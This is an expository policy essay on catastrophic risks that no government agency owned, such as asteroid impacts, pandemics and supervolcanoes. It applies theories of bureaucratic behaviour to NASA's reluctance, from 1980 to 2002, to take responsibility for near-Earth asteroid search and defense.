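# Catastrophic risks that no agency owned: how asteroid impact and pandemics got designated owners, and whether AI could

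## What it means for a catastrophic risk to have no owner

In October 2002, a US House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids that might strike the Earth. The hearing record, *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (House Committee on Science, 2003), shows that the subcommittee still had to ask which federal agency should deal with them, 21 years after NASA had convened a workshop on the danger. The main thing missing was a part of the government with the duty to act on what was known.

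The same difficulty arises with a small group of hazards that includes severe pandemics, the largest volcanic eruptions and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. They are rare or have never happened, and they cut across the way governments divide their work. An orphan risk is a recognized hazard of this kind that no body has a duty to reduce. Two risks that might once have been called orphans, asteroid impact and pandemics, now have offices in the US government. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and a 2022 law created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Deciding whether these offices count as owners requires a definition of ownership that depends on more than a title.

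### Rare and severe

A low-probability, high-consequence risk is very unlikely to strike in any given year but would do enormous damage if it did. The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) treats asteroid impacts as the extreme example. In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the planetary scientist Chapman wrote that impacts stand apart because their worst consequences exceed those of any other known hazard, including nuclear war, and because a major one is extremely unlikely within any period that matters to politicians.

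Suppose a global impact catastrophe has a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 1.5 billion people. That is an average of 3,000 deaths a year. These illustrative figures come from *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994), which describes its result as very approximate.

Now consider an official who serves a four-year term. The chance that nothing happens in one year is 1 − 1/500,000, and the chance that nothing happens in four is that number multiplied by itself four times:

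(1 − 1/500,000)⁴ ≈ 0.999992

The official can therefore ignore the hazard and be 99.9992 percent sure of leaving office before it strikes. A disease that killed 3,000 people every year would have the same long-run average death toll, but the official would have to explain 12,000 deaths after four years in office.

Estimates of the average number of deaths a year range from hundreds, in Chapman's account, to more than 1,000, the National Research Council's figure for the period before astronomers began searching systematically for large asteroids. The difference hardly changes the official's situation, because even if impacts came ten times as often as Sagan and Ostro supposed, the chance of four years without one would still be above 99.99 percent.

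Today's asteroid risk is much lower than any of these figures, because astronomers have found most of the large objects and established that none of those will hit the Earth within the next century. In 1998 they knew of about 200 asteroids wider than a kilometer, roughly 20 percent of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) puts the count at 874, with an estimated 50 left to find. The National Research Council had already lowered its estimate to an average of 91 deaths a year when the search was 85 percent complete.

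Average deaths may not be the right measure. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged that tobacco was killing about 3 million people a year, so a critic could reasonably want the money spent there, but they replied that the end of civilization is a different kind of disaster, however improbable. Anyone who accepts that reply has to compare asteroids with every other hazard that might end civilization, and Sagan and Ostro asked what systematic effort anyone was making to list those hazards. In 1994, the job of comparing them had no clear owner either. Congress ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022, and RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, covers six such hazards, including AI.

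### Five parts of ownership

A body owns a risk if it meets five conditions. A town's fire service, for example, usually meets all five.

1. A law gives the body a duty that covers the risk. The town's charter obliges the service to fight fires anywhere within the town limits, including the warehouse district that nobody visits.
2. A named official answers for the result. When a school burns down, the town council knows that it must summon the fire chief.
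3. The body has its own money and staff. The service has a line in the town budget and crews on its payroll, and does not have to borrow a truck from the parks department.
4. The body can act, or can make others act. The fire marshal can order a nightclub to unchain its exits or close.
5. Someone outside the body checks its work. A state inspector times how long the crews take to arrive and publishes the answer.

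These conditions can be met to different degrees. A statute binds an agency more firmly than a letter from the White House, and a budget of $4 million buys less than one of $40 million. A designation (the law, order or letter that names a body as responsible for a risk) can meet at most the first two conditions.

Useful work on a risk can go on for years without an owner, so the test does not show whether the work is succeeding. By the 2002 hearing, telescopes that NASA paid for had found more than half of the kilometer-sized asteroids, yet the chairman still said that no agency was responsible for the issue as a whole. When a risk has no owner, whoever is doing the work may stop, or decline to take the next step, without failing in any duty.

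### Orphaned, divided, nominal or accepted

A town with no fire service has an orphan risk. Divided ownership, in which several bodies are each responsible for part of a risk but none for the whole, is less obvious. At a railroad crossing, for example, the railroad may look after the track, the county the road, and the police the traffic, while nobody has the job of reducing collisions. Dividing the work is normal and often sensible, since no single agency has all the skills needed for a large disaster. It becomes a problem when nobody has to check for work that no agency has been assigned.

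A nominal owner has been designated but lacks the money, staff or power to do the job, like a town fire chief who has no engine. In some respects this may be worse than having no chief, because councillors who believe they have dealt with the risk of fire are likely to stop asking about it.

Governments also leave some risks alone on purpose, and these shouldn't be counted as unowned. A government accepts a risk when someone with the authority to act weighs the cost of acting against the benefit and decides against it. Long-period comets, which take more than 200 years to circle the Sun, come close to being an example. In 2003, a scientific team estimated that they made up less than about 1 percent of the total impact risk, concluded that no proposed survey could come close to cataloging them, and advised spending the limited money on asteroids. The National Research Council reported this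 reasoning without disputing it, but noted that comets will make up more of the remaining risk as surveys deal with the asteroids, and may come to dominate it.

Even with advice from scientists, a government accepts a risk in the full sense only when an official decides to accept it and gives reasons that others can inspect. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell an accepted risk from a neglected one, and an agency that never considered a hazard can later claim to have judged it too small.

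### Who answers for a supervolcano?

For the risk that a volcano erupts and people nearby get no warning, the US Geological Survey, the federal earth-science agency, passes most of the test for an owner. It is responsible for issuing timely warnings of eruptions, and *U.S. Geological Survey Volcano Hazards Program* (Stovall, Wilkins and colleagues, 2016) describes its funded program for doing so. The duty rests on the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the Survey alone holds it, according to the National Academies' *Review of the U.S. Geological Survey's Volcano Hazards Program* (2000). The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration keeps aircraft informed about ash, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hawaii's Active Volcanoes* explains.

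A supervolcano can produce eruptions far larger than any in recorded history. Sulphate and ash in the atmosphere would block sunlight and might cool the whole planet for a time, and crops would fail far from the volcano. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Supervolcanic eruption overview extract from Global Catastrophic Risk report 2022* (2023) reports no current prospect of making such an eruption less likely. People can prepare by stockpiling food and developing foods that depend less on sunlight, such as mushrooms and bacteria, which the foundation thinks could significantly reduce the death rate.

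The stakes of super-eruptions are comparable with those of asteroids. *A giant volcano could end human life on Earth*, an opinion article in Gulf News, supposes that a super-eruption would kill a tenth of humanity. If one comes every 714,000 years, that averages a little over 1,000 deaths a year; if one comes every 45,000 years, it averages roughly 17,000. This range is too wide to rank the two risks confidently, but even its low end matches the Research Council's figure for asteroids before the search for them began. Telescopes can lower the asteroid figure by ruling out impacts, but they can't rule out eruptions.

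It is unclear who is responsible for dealing with a worldwide harvest failure. The Survey's duty is to warn, and it holds no food stocks. The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk names supervolcanoes as a threat and counts food as a basic need, but the U.S. Code's list of officials who must take part in the assessment omits the Secretary of Agriculture, though it allows others to join. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into the subject, it knew of no organization working explicitly to reduce the humanitarian risk from large eruptions. *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022) reports that researchers at Cambridge and Birmingham found the world "woefully underprepared" for the effects of such eruptions on food, climate and supply chains.

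Agencies for farming, disaster relief and diplomacy would all have work to do after an eruption, but it seems too generous to call this divided ownership, as a defender of the present arrangements could. A duty to help afterwards is different from a duty to reduce the harm beforehand, and the difference is large for food. Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, another opinion piece, points out that nobody can start an industry in the month the harvest fails.

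The possibility that governments have quietly accepted the risk is harder to rule out, because the odds in any one year are small enough that a reasonable official might do so. Live Science counters that the odds look small only if one considers each catastrophe separately, and that many of the preparations are cheap. Either way, RAND assessed the likelihood and consequences, which is different from deciding to accept the risk. The best reading is that volcano warning has an owner and the global harvest failure does not. Whether a risk has an owner depends on how broadly one defines it, since an agency may own the trigger of a disaster while nobody owns most of its consequences.

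### How Washington assigns a risk

In the United States, Congress gives an agency its tasks in one kind of law, an authorization, and supplies the money in another, an appropriation. An authorization can include a sum of money, but this is only permission to spend, and an appropriation does not have to follow. In 2019 Congress authorized a National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System and $55 million to pay for it, and the authorization of funds expired in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress provided funds to begin building the system in fiscal 2022, according to the Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System*. Meanwhile, the U.S. Geological Survey was telling Congress that it could not monitor many of the most threatening volcanoes well enough to give adequate warning.

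Small bodies close to the president make many of the decisions about who does what in the executive branch. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates the agencies that work on it. The National Security Council does the same for defense and foreign policy. Both can convene departments and settle disputes between them, but neither operates observatories or warehouses.

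Congress gave OSTP unusually direct instructions about asteroids. Holdren (2013), in *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, recounted that a 2008 authorization act required his office to recommend an agency to protect the country from an expected impact, and that a 2010 act required it to assign one. OSTP worked out its answer with the national security staff and the president's budget office. Under the resulting plans, NASA would give first notice of a threatening object. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates the federal response to domestic disasters, would then pass the warning on within the United States through its existing channels.

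Two kinds of auditor do much of the outside checking on agencies. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and examines how agencies carry out their tasks and spend their money. Inspectors general work inside agencies, but the law protects their independence, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Both can publish embarrassing findings but can't compel an agency to act on them. In June 2025, NASA's inspector general issued a report on how the agency manages its planetary defense strategy. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists it among the studies of the asteroid hazard.

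## Why agencies decline to take on such risks

An auditor can check only the tasks an agency already has, and agencies often try not to take on new ones. For years, NASA resisted responsibility for defending the Earth against asteroids, even while it paid for telescopes to find them. The usual explanation is that voters seldom reward prevention, officials fear blame more than they want credit, agencies protect the work they already do, and everyone who would benefit from protection can wait for someone else to pay. Each of these premises is open to a serious objection, and under a rival theory, agencies would compete for unclaimed work.

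### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched records of federal disaster spending, disaster damage and votes in more than 3,000 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to estimate whether the president's party gained votes where the federal government had spent more on disasters in the previous three years.

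Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of a county's vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, which includes flood control and training for emergency crews, had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when it reached people directly, as when the government compensated farmers for lost crops. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

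Preparedness nevertheless seems to have been a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following four-year election cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defenses go on working after that, but they wear out, and savings in the distant future are worth less today. Assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual wear, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 with each cycle:

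7.37 × (1/1.48 + 1/1.48² + 1/1.48³ + …) = 7.37/0.48 ≈ 15

A dollar of preparedness was therefore worth about $15. This is an average, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes a similar figure of $13 from the US Chamber of Commerce. Healy and Malhotra's estimate is based on hazards that recur every few years, so it doesn't measure what a dollar spent on asteroids or supervolcanoes would return.

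The main challenge is evidence that voters want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent would do the reverse. When the survey described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other, spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In actual elections, too, voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums generally.

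These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's because the survey told every respondent what the governor had spent, whereas few voters in a real election know how much went into levees. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and they cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who expects no votes for prevention has the same incentive whether voters are indifferent to it or unaware of it. Publicity could help reformers only if voters are unaware.

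Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. In southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year, Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. They favored candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness, but they valued successful preparedness about as much as successful relief. People in Malawi can see within a year or two whether a flood channel works, but nobody alive today is likely to see whether a defense against a global impact catastrophe does.

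Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model to reach a bleaker conclusion. In the model, fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them and would punish anyone who spent more. Hartmann explains that voters do this because they know less than politicians about the danger and can't tell an honest warning from an excuse to profit from prevention contracts. This problem should be worst for hazards that only a few specialists can assess.

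A disaster can change the incentives for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond for their own flood defenses. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The poll questions differed, so the real decline was probably smaller.

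### Blame and invisible success

Agency heads answer to elected politicians. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians act mainly to avoid blame for unpopular actions, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass difficult decisions to others, and sometimes give up powers that could have earned them credit.

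In *The Blame Game*, Hood finds the same behavior throughout government, including in the design of organizations. Blame avoidance in this broader sense means that officials choose tasks and structures to escape blame for failure. An official can delegate a dangerous job or share it among so many partners that nobody can be singled out for blame. Hood also describes abstinence, which means not providing a service at all because it might go wrong.

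Officials have some reason to behave this way. *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, in The Mandarin, describes research in which Nielsen and Moynihan gave elected politicians data on public organizations' performance. The politicians became more willing to hold managers responsible when the data showed poor results, but not when it showed good ones.

The owner of a rare risk would suffer more from this imbalance than most officials. If the defense works, nothing happens, and nothing would probably have happened without it. False alarms, on the other hand, are visible. Suppose that the owner of the asteroid hazard has a 1 in 50 chance each year of issuing a warning that proves false. The number is invented, but it shows the size of the problem. Over a four-year term, the chance of at least one false alarm is

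1 − (49/50)⁴ ≈ 7.8 percent

while the chance of a global impact catastrophe, at Sagan and Ostro's illustrative odds, is about 0.0008 percent. The official is nearly 10,000 times as likely to have to explain a needless evacuation as to face the real event.

The same arithmetic also supports an objection. An agency is unlikely to be blamed for failing to stop such an improbable event, so an ambitious one might take the title and do very little. Fear of blame should therefore matter more for pandemics, which happen often enough to ruin careers, than for large asteroids. Accepting blame can also help leaders politically. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found in survey experiments that elected executives who accept blame during a crisis keep more public support than those who deflect it. But their result applies to leaders already facing a crisis, while an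 agency head deciding whether to accept a new duty can still avoid one.

Hood adds that blame can help to pin down responsibility. A politician who fears being blamed for a disaster has a motive to name somebody else as responsible for it, and the cheapest way to do that is to designate an agency and give it little money. If politicians assign tasks to avoid blame and agencies refuse them for the same reason, the risk will probably end up with an owner in name only.

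### The work an agency already does

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads generally care more about autonomy than about size. They want work they can control, without rivals or conflicting demands. An agency with a clear core task also attracts and trains people who see other work as a distraction. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of narcotics enforcement for years, although it would have brought him more agents and money.

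Wilson advises executives who want autonomy to look for tasks that nobody else performs, which makes a risk that no agency owns attractive. He also advises them to avoid tasks far from their agency's core work and to be wary of joint ventures, and most unowned risks involve both. Whether an agency accepts such a risk therefore depends largely on how the work is divided. An agency full of astronomers might agree to search for asteroids but refuse to plan the evacuation of a city.

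Wilson also described agencies where outsiders can observe the activities but not the results. His example was an army in peacetime, which can show that its soldiers have drilled but not that they would win. Managers of such agencies tend to rely on rules and routines because they have no results to guide them. An agency that owned a rare risk would be in a similar position, and would have good reason to prefer the parts of the job it can count, such as objects found or doses stored.

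Wilson's theory has a weakness: an agency's core task can be defined in different ways. One NASA administrator could call planetary defense a natural extension of space science, and the next could call it a job for the military. If an analyst defines the core task only after seeing what the agency refused, the theory can explain any outcome. A fair test requires identifying the core task beforehand, from the agency's founding law and where most of its money and staff go.

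### Waiting for someone else to pay

Protection against a catastrophe is usually a public good. One of Hartmann's examples is a dam, which protects everyone in the area whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one household doesn't leave less protection for the next. Anyone who expects a neighbor to build the dam can therefore avoid paying and still be protected.

Suppose that 20 countries would each gain $10 million from a telescope survey that costs $50 million. The survey is worth $200 million to them together, yet no country would pay for it alone. If one large country instead received 30 percent of the benefit, or $60 million, it would gain even after paying the full cost, and the other 19 could contribute nothing. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about military alliances in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and predicted that large members would pay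 more than their share of the cost.

The harm done by free-riding also depends on the kind of protection. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguished goods that a single best effort can supply from goods that depend on the weakest link. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, because one successful mission protects everybody. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Free-riding should therefore do less harm to asteroid defense, which one rich country can buy alone, than to protection against pandemics, which requires other countries to act too.

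Agencies within one government can wait for each other to act, much as countries do. The agency that acts pays from its own budget, while the whole population benefits. But unlike countries, agencies answer to a higher authority. Congress or the president can end the waiting by assigning the risk to one agency, so the public-good argument explains a long delay inside a government only if Congress and the president also had reasons not to assign it.

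### Why agencies might compete instead

The economist William Niskanen, by contrast, thought bureaucrats were too eager to expand. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he argued that agency heads try to enlarge their budgets because salaries, power and reputation tend to grow with the budget. The agency usually knows what its work costs and Congress does not, so the agency can offer a large package that Congress must accept or reject as a whole.

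Suppose Congress would pay $9 million for one survey telescope, $16 million for two, $21 million for three and $24 million for four, and each telescope costs $6 million. Two are the best purchase, since they are worth $4 million more than they cost, the largest surplus of the four options. An agency that wants the largest possible budget will instead propose four for $24 million, the most Congress would pay for them, and end up twice as large as it should be.

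If Niskanen is right, several agencies should compete to take on an unclaimed catastrophic risk. They would have no incumbent to displace, the stakes are enormous, and few people in Congress can judge how much protection is enough. This prediction is the best reason to doubt that agencies shun such risks.

However, Niskanen's theory requires a sponsor who is willing to pay. If Congress values every telescope at half as much, because voters don't notice them, the first is worth $4.5 million but still costs $6 million, so the agency has no budget to seek. An unfunded duty is even worse for an agency that wants a bigger budget, because it has to take the money from programs it already runs. Niskanen later put more weight on the discretionary budget, which is what remains after an agency has covered the cost of its required work, and an unfunded duty reduces that remainder. His theory can therefore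 explain refusals too, provided that the agencies refused work that came without money.

### Neglect as a sound ranking

Agencies may be right to decline these risks. Preparing for an improbable disaster takes money from programs with more certain benefits, and there are many conceivable catastrophes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that trying to prevent each predicted danger is often a poor strategy, because many predictions are wrong and the spending leaves a society with less when something unexpected happens. He generally preferred resilience, meaning a broad capacity to recover and learn. A country with good hospitals and a strong economy is better prepared for many disasters, including ones nobody has thought of.

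This is a reasonable case against expensive defenses. It is weaker against cheap efforts to find out whether a danger is real, and weakest for disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them. It also depends on somebody having made the comparison. NASA can weigh an asteroid survey against a mission to Mars, but not against vaccines, which another department funds. Each agency might rank its own programs sensibly while the government as a whole neglects a risk it would have chosen to reduce if it had compared them all.

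### Predictions

Each explanation implies something about who will claim a rare risk and who will refuse it.

| Explanation | Likely to claim the risk | Likely to refuse it | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reward relief | Politicians, soon after a visible disaster | Politicians in quiet years | Generous funding that lasts through long quiet periods |
| Officials avoid blame | Bodies that can give advice without answering for the result | Bodies that would have to issue warnings or orders | An agency volunteers for sole responsibility |
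| Agencies protect their core task | Agencies whose staff and equipment already suit the work | Agencies that would have to learn a new trade | An agency seeks work far from its core |
| Protection is a public good | The country that gains most, if one effort is enough | Small countries, and agencies that would pay from their own budgets | Many small countries pay without pressure |
| Agencies seek budgets | Any agency, if new money comes with the task | Agencies that would receive a duty and no money | An agency turns down a well-funded task |
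| Neglect is a sound priority | Agencies with new evidence that the risk is large or cheap to reduce | Agencies whose analysis ranks it low | Policy changes after a scare that added no new evidence |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some behavior fits more than one. For example, the nuclear weapons laboratories' interest in deflecting asteroids fits both Wilson's explanation and Niskanen's, since the work matched the laboratories' skills and might have brought them money.

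Cases where the theories disagree are the most informative. If Congress offers an agency a large budget for work outside its core task, Niskanen would expect it to accept and Wilson would expect it to resist. If the new money is for familiar work, both would expect it to accept, so a refusal would suggest that the agency fears blame or has concluded that the risk is small. The agency's own analysis, if it made one, might show which reason applied.

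## Asteroids, 1980 to 2004: a known danger that NASA would not claim

NASA's handling of asteroids is a fair test of these predictions. Its officials knew about the danger for more than twenty years, and members of Congress repeatedly made them explain in public why they did not want a larger role in reducing it.

### How scientists recognized the danger

A few astronomers wrote as early as the 1940s that an asteroid might strike the Earth, and in the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how it might stop one. Neither effort had much effect. The idea gained a following in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science*. They had found an unusual amount of iridium, a metal scarce in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, in a thin layer of rock at Gubbio in Italy.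 The layer formed 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, and the team proposed that an asteroid about six miles wide had caused the extinction. Geologists recognized the crater, in Mexico's Yucatán, about a decade later.

Chapman recounts that a panel of outside advisers suggested in June 1980 that NASA investigate the impact hazard, and that NASA held a workshop on it in Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The participants, led by the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, estimated how often impacts occur, heard a proposal for a search telescope, and discussed sending nuclear explosives to destroy a threatening object. They drafted a 90-page report, which NASA intended to release but never did.

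Chapman, who had attended the Snowmass meeting, concluded that Shoemaker never finished the report because he had taken on too much work, although one participant's worry about the effect of nuclear defenses on the Cold War had added to the delay. Chapman had asked Shoemaker, other members and the NASA official in charge whether the talk of nuclear weapons had scared NASA off, as some people later suspected. So NASA had not refused to act, but an agency with a duty to deal with the hazard would have had to find somebody else to finish the report.

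The conclusions did not reach the public until 1989, when Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA scientist, published them in a popular book. A year earlier, the two had submitted a paper on the present-day risk to a conference on mass extinctions. The organizers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the discussion of the dinosaurs, but then gave them space for a poster.

### Two studies for Congress

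In 1989 a small asteroid passed the Earth, and an exaggerated NASA press release about it made headlines around the world. The professional society of aerospace engineers lobbied Congress for a better search and won the support of George Brown, a senior Democrat on the House science committee. In September 1990 the committee amended NASA's authorization bill to ask the agency for two workshop studies within a year. One would plan a much faster search for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and the other would consider how to deflect or destroy them. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) reprints the text, which does not specify who would act on the studies.

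Morrison chaired the search study and reported in January 1992. His committee proposed a Spaceguard Survey, a name it borrowed from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, with six telescopes whose mirrors would measure 2.5 meters across. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, and in 25 years they would find 90 percent of the Earth-crossing asteroids wider than a kilometer. Over the whole period the bill would come to

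50 + (25 × 10) = $300 million

The resulting catalog would cover about three-quarters of dangerous objects. If none of those were heading for the Earth, the remaining risk would be about a quarter of the original. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit far into the future, so the telescopes did not have to catch it on its final approach. *The Spaceguard Survey* gives the usual warning as at least several decades. Many of the remaining objects would be long-period comets, which are harder to find early. The same telescopes could detect nearly all the comets on course for the Earth, but with only about a year's warning, according to *The Spaceguard Survey*.

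The deflection study met at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and it attracted people who did want a role. Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, came with his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had championed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defense program that critics called Star Wars, and many of the laboratory researchers had prepared talks on adapting its technology. According to Chapman, they relied on a flawed analysis by Wood, who thought very small asteroids were a great danger. These arrive often and behave somewhat like missiles, but they burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Teller also wanted to practice by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. Chapman is not a neutral witness, since he objected at the time and had his name taken off the report.

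The organizers kept reporters out of the meeting, which made the reporters more curious. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Asteroid defense already had what scientists called a giggle factor, because it sounded like something Chicken Little would worry about. Humorists had mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for taking it seriously. Now people also suspected that weapons scientists, and some astronomers who wanted telescopes, were using the threat to get money. Carl Sagan raised the more serious objection that a technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer one toward it.

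At a House hearing in March 1993, Brown acknowledged that no member had ever lost a constituent to an asteroid, but argued that pressure from Congress might move the administration to act. The pressure had little effect on NASA. Wesley Huntress, the agency's head of space science, described the modest searches already under way. NASA gave Congress short, watered-down reports on the two workshops, printed few copies and issued no press releases. In 1992 it had invited astronomers to compete for a reported $1.5 million in search funds, but less than $500,000 was left when it awarded the money the next year. Chapman attributes this partly to the giggle factor and the row over Teller. He also writes that Huntress saw work on the hazard as competing with the basic research he favored.

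### From Jupiter to the 1998 goal

In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left black spots as large as Earth, visible through a small telescope. Before the last fragment hit, Congress had asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker chaired this committee too, and again finished late. His group proposed a ten-year search for about $60 million, a fifth of what the 1992 plan would have cost over 25 years. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* includes a suggested budget for the first five years. NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search because money was tight. Congress held no hearing on the report. By then the excitement over Jupiter had faded, Republicans controlled the House, and the aide to Brown who had kept the subject alive was gone.

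The next push came from a false alarm. On March 11, 1998, the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects the world's asteroid observations, told astronomers that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. *20 years of tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes the alert. Other astronomers ruled out the impact within a day, but the story had already made front pages, and Hollywood was about to release two films about impacts.

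In May, a House subcommittee called NASA in again. Carl Pilcher, who ran its solar system program, promised to catalog 90 percent of the near-Earth objects wider than a kilometer within a decade. According to NASA's summary of the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), he added that the agency had doubled the search budget to $3 million a year. The chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, complained that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of the Earth, but not a few million for the search. Gregory Canavan, a Los Alamos physicist, thought the search money fell short by a third to a half.

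In July, NASA announced a small office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, its center in Pasadena, California, to coordinate the search. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, explains that the program could not afford a new network of telescopes, so astronomers refitted old ones that had been little used.

Nobody had made a similar promise about what to do after a discovery. A member asked at the May hearing whether federal agencies had discussed how they would respond to an imminent impact, and the witnesses indicated that the agencies had done little. Chapman testified that FEMA had little appreciation of the hazard, and he wrote later that year that neither FEMA nor other disaster specialists had taken a serious interest in it. He noted that emergency managers were occupied with the latest floods and storms, and doubted that they would know what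 to make of a hazard that nobody in modern times had experienced. This is one astronomer's view, and FEMA had no witness at the hearing to respond.

### The hearing of October 2002

On October 3, 2002, Rohrabacher's subcommittee asked who would look for the next size down, asteroids a few hundred meters wide that could devastate a region or send a huge wave across an ocean. In the hearing's charter, a briefing paper that the House Committee on Science published with the transcript, the staff called the lack of a unified federal plan the critical issue. Several groups were promoting separate telescopes, and nobody had the job of choosing among them.

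Leaving the work to the existing search would have taken a long time. Brian Marsden, who directed the Minor Planet Center, estimated that there were 40,000 near-Earth objects down to 200 or 300 meters across. Astronomers knew of about 1,800 and were adding 400 a year:

(40,000 − 1,800) ÷ 400 ≈ 96 years

Edward Weiler, by now NASA's head of space science, was proud of the current search and promised to finish it by 2008. But he testified that NASA, as a space agency, should join a further search only if it required a telescope in space, because other agencies knew more about observing from the ground. When Representative Bart Gordon pressed him to name such an agency, he chose the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research and several national observatories.

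Weiler had respectable reasons. Nobody yet knew how many small asteroids there were, and he expected the current search to produce a much better estimate by the end of the decade. No independent study had compared one large telescope with smaller ones or with a satellite, and the proposed limit of 300 meters came from groups that hoped to build the telescopes. He also argued that anyone trying to deflect an asteroid would need to know its mass and structure, which NASA's spacecraft could measure. NASA had committed about $1.6 billion to such missions, past and planned. The Foundation's own charter described the Foundation as the lead federal agency for ground-based astronomy. Morrison agreed with Weiler that the necessary study did not exist, but declined to say which agency should do the searching. Gordon suggested that Morrison may have declined because NASA paid his salary.

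Other witnesses disputed the division of labor. A National Research Council survey that Weiler had requested had just recommended that NASA and the Foundation split the cost of a large survey telescope, at about $125 million. Joseph Burns, a Cornell astronomer who spoke for the survey, pointed out that the 1958 law creating NASA allowed it to build and operate research facilities. He added that the Foundation had a reputation for struggling to complete large projects and spent very little on the solar system. Marsden said of a ground-based search, "I don't know what other organization would do it." Weiler rejected the equal split and cited another advisory committee, which wanted the Foundation to lead. The Foundation had no witness at the hearing, so the subcommittee could not ask whether it wanted the job.

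Representative Anthony Weiner asked why a search from the ground was inappropriate for an agency that already spent so much on ground-based astronomy. The total was about $160 million over ten years, or $16 million a year, roughly four times what NASA was spending on the asteroid search. Weiler wrote afterwards that NASA paid for such observations when its space missions needed them. The asteroid surveys did not support missions, he wrote, and NASA conducted them to comply with a directive from Congress.

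Brigadier General Simon "Pete" Worden of the Air Force, an astronomer by training, came closest to volunteering. He testified that in June 2002 a small asteroid had exploded over the Mediterranean with about the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Had it exploded over India or Pakistan, then close to war, either country might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack. He proposed adding an asteroid warning center to the military's existing warning center at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, with probably fewer than ten extra staff. But he spoke only for himself. The Defense Department had no position on asteroids, the Air Force budget had no line for them, and the department would help NASA only if it could do so at little cost. When Rohrabacher asked whether the Air Force would have to knock an asteroid off course, Worden replied that its job was whatever others assigned to it. He later wrote that national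 leaders should decide who took charge, and that the military would do an outstanding job if asked.

Rohrabacher then asked who was working on deflection. "Buck Rogers, I think," Burns answered. Worden said scientists had produced plenty of proposals, but none was official government work. Weiler conceded that the country would probably be unprepared with only 18 months' notice, though he expected the catalog to give much more warning.

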